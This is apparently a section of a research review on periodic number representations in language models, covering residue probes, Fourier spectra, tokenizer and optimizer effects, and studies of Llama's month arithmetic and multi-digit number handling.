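If the periods come from the way people write numbers, they should change with the base. Fu and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to six digits in bases 10, 15 and 16. Linear probes could again recover n mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and could recover n mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the probes performed at chance and the spectrum had peaks at apparently random frequencies.

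The result for base 15 is good evidence that the network itself does not favour a period of 10. The failure in base 16 is harder to explain. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which applies when a modulus is the product of two numbers with no common factor. For example, a remainder modulo 10 is equivalent to a remainder modulo 2 together with one modulo 5, so a network can compute the two separately. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 has no such split, so they argue that training puts too little pressure on the model to learn smaller cycles such as odd and even.

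A study of multiplication gives some support to the idea that networks use this split. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer Transformers to multiply four-digit numbers with one token per digit. Each digit of the answer is a sum of products plus a carry, modulo 10. A model trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% right. Another model was first trained with the intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed, and it got 100% right.

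In the successful model's last hidden state, the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism. The even digits were at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of the other, with an edge joining each pair of digits that differ by 5. The main direction of variation gave the remainder modulo 2, and the next two gave the remainder modulo 5. With ten digits, the only possible periods are 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2, and periods 10, 5 and 2 were enough to reconstruct the hidden state well.

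An answer that wraps doesn't guarantee such a pattern. The unsuccessful model eventually learned the third digit from the right, but the researchers saw no obvious structure in its hidden state at that position.

The lack of coprime factors can't by itself explain the failure in base 16. The last digit in base 16 determines a number's remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8, and these smaller cycles also help with addition. Knowing whether the answer's last digit is even rules out eight of the sixteen possibilities, and knowing its remainder modulo 4 leaves only four. But 4 and 12 have the same remainders modulo 2, 4 and 8, so the model also needs a wave that distinguishes all sixteen digits, such as one with period 16.

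Networks also learn modular addition when the modulus can't be split into coprime factors. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks with many moduli, including primes and powers of two such as 64 and 256. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and the factors of the modulus made little difference.

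They explain this with an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. A wave that completes 11 cycles over 66 numbers has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, so a neuron with this wave can respond to exact remainder classes. A wave that completes 11 cycles over 67 numbers has no such exact classes, but it still takes similar values for certain groups of numbers. Combining several of these waves narrows down the answer, much as combining several remainders does. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for modulus n, on the order of log n random frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from all others with high probability.

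The random peaks in base 16 might therefore be part of a working method of addition. If each token holds three digits, a full token wraps at 16³ = 4096, which allows 2,048 frequencies. Only eight of these belong to the harmonic series of 16. A model that used a few of the others could add correctly even though a linear probe could not recover n mod 2 or n mod 16 from its embeddings. Or the model may not have learned to add at all. Its accuracy on new sums would show whether it had.

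Splitting numbers from the left doesn't solve the puzzle either. It would make some answers wrap at 16, so it should produce the harmonic series of 16 just as it produces that of 10.

Three bases are also too few to identify the cause. Bases 10 and 15 have coprime factors, but both are multiples of 5. Bases 12 and 14 would be good tests because both have coprime factors and neither is a multiple of 5. If coprime factors are the cause, models should learn readable residues in bases 12 and 14 but not in bases 9, 11 or 13.

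### Llama counts months in base 10

Ordinary text contains cyclic tasks, such as questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which month is six months after August, and similar questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the question covered no more than one full cycle, the model answered 82% correctly for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

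To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. It does the addition at the end of the question, in layer 18 of 32. Llama does arrange the months in a circle at the point where it reads the month's name, but at the end of the question the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25. A network trained only on months would probably add them with waves that fit a cycle of twelve.

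Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the hidden state from one prompt to another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". Copying it from the question about August into an unrelated addition problem tended to make the model answer 14. The model also represented 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although both lead to September. A circle of twelve months would put them at the same point. Even when the model answered a question about months incorrectly, copying its hidden state into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. Many of its mistakes therefore happen when it converts the sum back to a month.

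At layer 18, the model represents the sums as waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, as it does in ordinary addition problems. When the researchers used their addition probes to change these waves to match a different sum, the model's answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours shifted accordingly. They had to amplify the waves tenfold, so other parts of the hidden state probably also carry information about the sum.

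Most of the addition in this layer depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in its MLP. They fall into groups with different periods from the same list. Switching them off reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the MLP reduced it only to 86%. The neurons that mattered most for months and weekdays were all among these 28.

A cyclic task therefore doesn't always lead a model to develop waves with the task's period. The small networks in the theory start from random weights and learn a single task, whereas Llama learns many tasks at once, and sums are presumably much more common in its training text than questions about months. Once it can add numbers, it only needs to learn to convert months to numbers and back.

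This explains why features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 appear in a task with a cycle of twelve, but not where they came from. Feucht and colleagues studied a model that was already trained, which could have learned the features from the contexts of numbers, from sums in its training text, or from both. Sums in text could contribute because writers often put commas in long numbers. The commas split a number such as 12,345 into chunks that line up from the right when Llama reads it, so the parts of a sum can wrap at 1000.

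Sums can't be the only source of these periods, though, because the last digit was still partly readable when Fu and colleagues stopped their text-trained model from connecting numbers with each other.

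## What differences between model families do the explanations predict, and which are seen?

The uneven frequencies of numbers, the contexts they appear in, and sums that wrap round can each shape number embeddings. The table lists how each explanation predicts the embeddings should change when developers change the model or its training. Predictions marked "inferred" follow from the explanation but are not stated in the research, while the others come from Fu and colleagues.

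| Change | Frequency | Co-occurrence | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Peaks follow the counts of that tokenizer's number tokens (inferred) | Last digit readable wherever numbers of several digits have their own tokens (inferred) | Last digit readable if sums span several tokens, but not if every number is one token |
| Corpus | Weaker peaks in text with fewer round numbers (inferred) | Less readable digits when contexts carry less information | Periods match the number base |
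| Architecture | Same peaks in all | Readable digits in any model that uses context well (inferred) | Readable digits in any model that learns to add (inferred) |
| Optimizer | Same peaks | Same residues, perhaps not equally readable (inferred) | Same peaks if sums span several tokens |
| More arithmetic | No change unless it alters how common each number is (inferred) | Small changes through new contexts (inferred) | Stronger peaks, more readable digits (inferred) |
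| Larger model | No change (inferred) | More readable digits, up to a limit set by the text (inferred) | Same periods (inferred) |

The frequency explanation predicts peaks but not readable digits, so linear probes mainly test the other two explanations. Both predict a readable last digit in a large model trained on web text, so they are hard to tell apart in finished models.

### Residues in eight pretrained models

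Fu and colleagues collected the most extensive data by training linear probes on the embeddings of eight pretrained models. Kappa for n mod 2 and n mod 5 was at least 98.4% in every model. The table shows kappa, in percent, for the last digit and five other residues.

| Model | Parameters | mod 10 | mod 4 | mod 8 | mod 3 | mod 9 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
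| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3B | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

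The last digit is equally readable in all eight models, although they differ in size, architecture, tokenizer and training text. The readability of the other residues varies widely between models, and no explanation based on last digits predicts this. Among the hundred numbers below 1000 that end in 7, each remainder modulo 3 occurs 33 or 34 times, so the last digit contains almost no information about n mod 3.

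Even if the embeddings had separate coordinates for the units, tens and hundreds digits, a linear probe trained in the usual way to predict the remainder modulo 3 would stay close to chance. The remainder depends on the sum of the digits, but any single digit occurs almost equally often with each remainder, so the three remainder groups have nearly the same mean. Llama 3 8B must have something beyond separate digits, such as a wave of period 3.

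Evenness explains part of the results for n mod 4 and n mod 8. A probe that detects only whether a number is even scores 33.3% on n mod 4 and 14.3% on n mod 8, and all eight models do better on both. Waves of period 4 and 8 would work for sums that wrap at 1000 because, unlike waves of period 3, 7 and 9, they complete a whole number of cycles over 1000 numbers. For sums that never wrap, no period has an advantage.

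The way people use numbers may also help make n mod 3 readable. Pajot and colleagues found that multiples of 3 are slightly more common in text than other numbers and that multiples of 7 are not, which suggests that people have more uses for groups of three. This fits the order in which the residues become readable, since several models have n mod 3 but only DeepSeek-V3 has n mod 7. Divisibility exercises may also contribute, because representing n mod 3 helps a model predict the answer to "Is 351 divisible by 3?"

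Model size may also matter. Across the three Llama models, kappa for n mod 3 rises from 34.3% to 73.7% to 99.8% as the models grow. But Mamba-2.8B is smaller than Falcon-Mamba-7B and has a much higher score, so size can't be the only cause. The Llama trend also doesn't hold for n mod 4, which is least readable in the largest model.

Researchers could separate the effects of model size and training text by training models of one size on corpora that differ only in how much arithmetic they contain. Fu and colleagues' models cover only the two extremes, web text and nothing but sums. Adding exercises on division by 7 to the web text would be a particularly clear test, because accuracy on n mod 7 starts at chance.

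### A number can be identifiable while n mod 7 is not

An embedding can contain the information needed to work out n mod 7 even when a probe for it scores near chance. Kadlčík and colleagues trained a different kind of probe to identify the exact number from its embedding, and it was almost always right for most Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. The exact number determines the remainder modulo 7.

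The probe maps the embedding to 100 values and compares them with a code for each integer from 0 to 999, built from fixed sines and cosines. It picks the integer whose code matches best. Because all the codes use the same waves, the probe can identify numbers that were absent from its training data. It always failed on random vectors and on embeddings assigned to the wrong numbers, so its success depends on how the model arranges the numbers.

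This probe chooses the best of a thousand scores, while a linear probe for n mod 7 has only seven scores. One of those seven must be high for 3, 10, 17 and every seventh number after that. A weighted sum of coordinates contains only the frequencies in the coordinates, so waves of period 10 and 100 can't add up to a wave of period 7. The linear probes therefore show which waves are strong enough to use, and the table suggests that DeepSeek-V3 has usable waves at many more periods than Llama 3 8B.

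### Architecture and optimizer

The pretrained models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of architecture. Fu and colleagues' own models allow a better comparison because they share a tokenizer and training text, and have between 316 and 320 million parameters. The researchers trained each architecture with two optimizers, the algorithms that use the error signal to update the weights. AdamW scales the step for each weight separately, while Muon makes the update to a whole weight matrix about equally large in all directions. The table shows kappa for the last digit.

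| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

All six models had nearly the same Fourier spectrum, as the frequency explanation predicts. They also all had readable last digits, so a model doesn't need a Transformer's attention to learn them. (The LSTM without residual connections remains the exception.)

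The Transformer leads with Muon and Mamba-2 leads with AdamW, so the ranking depends on the optimizer. Some of the differences may also be noise. Each figure averages thirty runs of the probe, but all thirty apparently use the same trained model. If we treat the thousand numbers as independent test cases, the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 2 points. The 3.4-point difference between the two Mamba-2 models could therefore be chance, but the 13.3-point difference between the two Transformers probably isn't. Even the larger difference could depend on tuning, because the researchers list only one set of learning rates for each optimizer.

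The Muon runs used Muon only for the weight matrices of the layers and updated the embeddings with AdamW, at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. The optimizer must therefore have affected the embeddings mostly indirectly. Layers that make better use of a number's last digit would send back a training signal that pushes the embeddings of numbers with different last digits further apart.

These differences might disappear with longer training. GPT-2 has a last-digit kappa of 99.9% with less than half as many parameters as Fu and colleagues' Transformer, so size clearly isn't a limit. If the digits become readable through many weak connections in text, more training should make them more readable. However, GPT-2 also had a different tokenizer and different training text.

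### Similar numbers in different families

Probes can show whether two models contain the same information, but not whether they arrange the numbers the same way. Štefánik and colleagues compared the arrangements directly by checking how well the 499,500 pairwise similarities among a thousand number embeddings match between models. Rotating all of a model's embeddings together does not affect this comparison.

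The match was close within and between the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families, though it was weaker for some models, especially in the Phi family.

The models' perfect agreement on the 63 strongest frequencies doesn't extend to the whole spectrum. Beyond about the 250 strongest of roughly 500 distinct frequencies, the models agreed more on random word pieces than on numbers. The researchers point out that most of the power in number embeddings lies in a few frequencies, so the weak ones may be mostly noise.

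Some of the agreement could come from the tokenizers, which are not independent across the three families. All eight models in the comparison have one token for each integer from 0 to 999. Llama 3 also shares GPT-4's rule for splitting numbers, and developers often reuse an existing tokenizer, as Altıntaş and colleagues note. The three families' tokenizers are probably even more closely related, because Meta, Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI all seem to have started from OpenAI's vocabulary for GPT-4.

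A shared tokenizer can't create similar embeddings by itself, but it splits the same text into the same tokens. In all three families, "199" is probably the first token of every year in the 1990s, so similar web text gives it similar contexts and a similar frequency. A tokenizer with whole years in its vocabulary, like GPT-2's, would use "199" differently.

Probes can read a number's last digit in GPT-2 and Mamba-2.8B, whose vocabularies lack single tokens for some numbers below 1000, so this doesn't require a complete set of three-digit tokens. The probes don't show whether models with different vocabularies also share the same overall arrangement of numbers. Comparing Llama 3 with GPT-2 on the number tokens they share would answer this, and would be a harder test of universality than adding another model with a GPT-4-style tokenizer.

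### The exception in the OLMo family

OLMo 2 32B's embeddings hardly resemble waves, unlike those of the smaller OLMo models. The tokenizer doesn't explain this difference, because the 32B model also has single tokens for 0 to 999, and none of the three explanations predicts it. The 32B model is more accurate than the smaller ones on addition but not on subtraction, where it gets 0.37% of problems wrong, compared with 0.17% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

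OLMo 2 32B may be less of an exception than it looks. Kadlčík and colleagues looked for waves in the directions along which the embeddings vary most. If something unrelated to number dominates those directions in this model, its waves could lie in directions with less variation. The low accuracy of their sine-and-cosine probe suggests that any waves are at least hard to use for identifying a number, but a probe for the last digit alone needs much less information. Fu and colleagues didn't include any OLMo model in their probes of pretrained models. A linear probe for n mod 10 and a Fourier transform over all coordinates would show whether OLMo 2 32B lacks periodic features.

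### Numbers that span several tokens

Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens in most of their models. They probed the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer. Across seven models, kappa was at least 98.1% for n mod 10 and 96.3% for n mod 100, but at chance for n mod 7. For n mod 1000, kappa ranged from 88.4% in Llama 3.2 1B to 99.0% in GPT-2 XL.

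This test is weaker for Llama than it appears. If the researchers drew the numbers evenly from the whole range, about 90% had six digits. Llama splits such a number into two groups of three, such as 451·847, so its last token already contains n mod 1000. GPT-2's last token often has only one or two digits, so GPT-2 must bring digits forward from earlier tokens to score 98.1% and 99.0%.

Štefánik and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B can do this too. They replaced the numbers in news text with longer ones, then used a probe to try to read each part of a number from the hidden state of its last token. The probe recovered the immediately preceding part with 99% accuracy. For numbers of more than three tokens, accuracy fell quickly for parts further back.

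### Models that read one digit at a time

A family that splits numbers into single digits has only ten number embeddings, so researchers have to look for periodic features in its hidden states. *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma 4, a current model, tokenizes each digit separately.

The most direct comparison comes from Levy and Geva's circular probes, which read the hidden state at a number's last token and worked about equally well on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Mistral receives only the last digit at that token, so it has to bring the earlier digits forward through attention. Llama has to do the same for half of the test numbers, those from 1000 to 1999, because it splits a four-digit number such as 1347 into 134 and 7. The similar scores therefore show that both models assemble a number's digits at its last token.

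Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses the circle. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and reversed the part of the hidden state that their probe reads for one digit, which should change that digit by 5. Reversing it for the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. Llama output exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would match the intended one 0.1% of the time.

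Features that encode whether a digit is even may explain why so many answers were close but wrong. A half turn on the period-10 circle adds 5 to a digit, which switches it between odd and even, but leaves a separate wave of period 2 unchanged. The circle and the wave would then encode conflicting information about whether the digit is even. If the wave has the stronger effect, the model would output a neighbour of the intended digit, an error of 1. Reversing both together would test this. Levy and Geva ran the experiment only on Llama, so it is still unclear whether Mistral uses its digit circles.

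*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a circular layout of digits in the deeper hidden states of Gemma, another model that splits numbers into digits, during addition. The study looked at the hundreds digit of the answer, which also tracks the size of the number. A curved line from small to large numbers could look much like a circle, so the layout would support a true cycle only if 0 and 9 were close together.

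Different model families can also make similar mistakes. When Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B to add seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, so the last digit was usually right. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count long rows of identical items. Once Gemini 3.7 Flash lost count, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. When asked for only the last digit, it answered correctly throughout the tested range. Such errors suggest that the model tracks the last digit separately from the hundreds. But Gemini writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the error could occur in that text rather than in a hidden state.

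### Breaks at 10 and 100

Cacioli compared Llama 3 with four models that split numbers into digits: Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5. Cacioli gave the models sentences such as "Approximately 12 cases were observed", varying the number, and measured the distance between the hidden states for each pair of numbers.

One description of these distances makes them depend only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. A second description adds a fixed extra distance when one number is below 10 and the other is not. The second fitted better in every layer of the main analysis, in all five models. The same was true for a boundary at 100, where the effect was much larger. Control tests with boundaries at 15 and 150 showed little or no effect.

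The break at 100 can occur without a change in the number of tokens, since Llama has a single token for both 99 and 100. In the digit-splitting models, the tokenizer could be responsible for the break, because 100 has one more token than 99. But an extra token doesn't consistently make the break larger. Llama's break was the smallest of the five models' at 10, but at 100 it was larger than that of Mistral, Gemma or Qwen.

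Cacioli suggests that the change in the number of characters is enough. But Llama's input doesn't include the characters inside its number tokens, so the difference must come from the contexts in which the numbers appear. For example, many writers spell out numbers below ten, so a larger share of the uses of the digits 1 to 9 is in scores, lists and labels.

These results show that Llama can learn from text a structure that digit-splitting models could get from their input. The break at 100 isn't evidence for a period of 10, though both come from the decimal system, because the last digits run through the same cycle on both sides of 100.

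### What a model has to produce

Tokenizers also change what a model has to predict, and this can affect hidden states more than the form of the input does. To separate these effects, Baeumel and colleagues trained small Transformers on three-digit addition with all four combinations of whole-number and single-digit tokens for input and output. The models wrote numbers from last digit to first, so that carries never depended on digits still to come.

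Linear probes were then used to read the digits of the answer at the equals sign. When the model had to produce the answer one digit at a time, only the last digit was readable, and probe accuracy for the tens and hundreds stayed near chance in every layer. When it had to produce the whole number at once, all three digits became readable by the last layer. The form of the input did not change either pattern.

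The input did affect accuracy, though. Among the best training runs, models that output whole numbers got 98.9% of the sums right when they read single digits, but only 85.3% when they read whole numbers.

At the equals sign in 347 + 231, Llama 3 must produce all of 578, while Gemma 2 must produce only the 5. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also stresses this difference. A probe for the answer's last digit at that position could therefore succeed in Llama and fail in Gemma, even if both models use the same kind of wave to produce that digit. A fair comparison would probe each model just before it writes the last digit. When writing digits in the ordinary order, Gemma may still compute some of the later ones early, because they determine whether there is a carry.

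A probe may be able to read digits from these small models even if the models have no periodic features. Many different sums have the same answer, so the probe could learn some answers individually instead of reading a pattern that extends to new numbers. Testing it on answers absent from its training data would rule this out.

### A direct test of the tokenizer

The fourteen models in TokSuite could isolate the tokenizer's effect on ordinary language training. Altıntaş and colleagues used them to study how well models cope with typos and unusual formatting, but nobody seems to have examined their number embeddings for periodic features.

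Three of the models use the tokenizers of Llama 3.2, GPT-4o and Comma, which split numbers into groups of three digits. Five others use tokenizers, including those of GPT-2 and BLOOM, whose training determined which numbers stay whole. If all eight vocabularies contain the same unbroken run of numbers, researchers could apply the Fourier transform and last-digit probes to that run in each model. The remaining six models process numbers as single digits or bytes, so researchers would need to test their hidden states instead.

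If contexts are the main source of readable digits, the last digit should be readable with both kinds of multi-digit tokenizer. The embedding for "199" should differ most between models that split years and models that keep years whole. If sums in text contribute much, tokenizers that cut numbers into groups of three should have an advantage, because more sums then wrap at 10, 100 or 1000.

The TokSuite models also have separate input and output vectors. The frequency argument applies directly only to the output vectors, so it predicts a clear frequency direction there and a less certain one in the input vectors. Fu and colleagues couldn't test this with their own models, which use the same vectors for both.

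Tokens that occur in several vocabularies start from the same random vector in every model, so some similarity between the trained embeddings could be left over from initialization. Researchers could control for this by subtracting the starting vectors or by probing each model separately. The models also trained on the same number of tokens, which meant the amount of text varied with the tokenizer. A hundred billion tokens correspond to 278 gigabytes of text with Comma's tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's, so some models trained on many more numbers than others. Altıntaş and colleagues trained four additional models on equal amounts of text, which could help separate the tokenizer's effect from that of training on more numbers.
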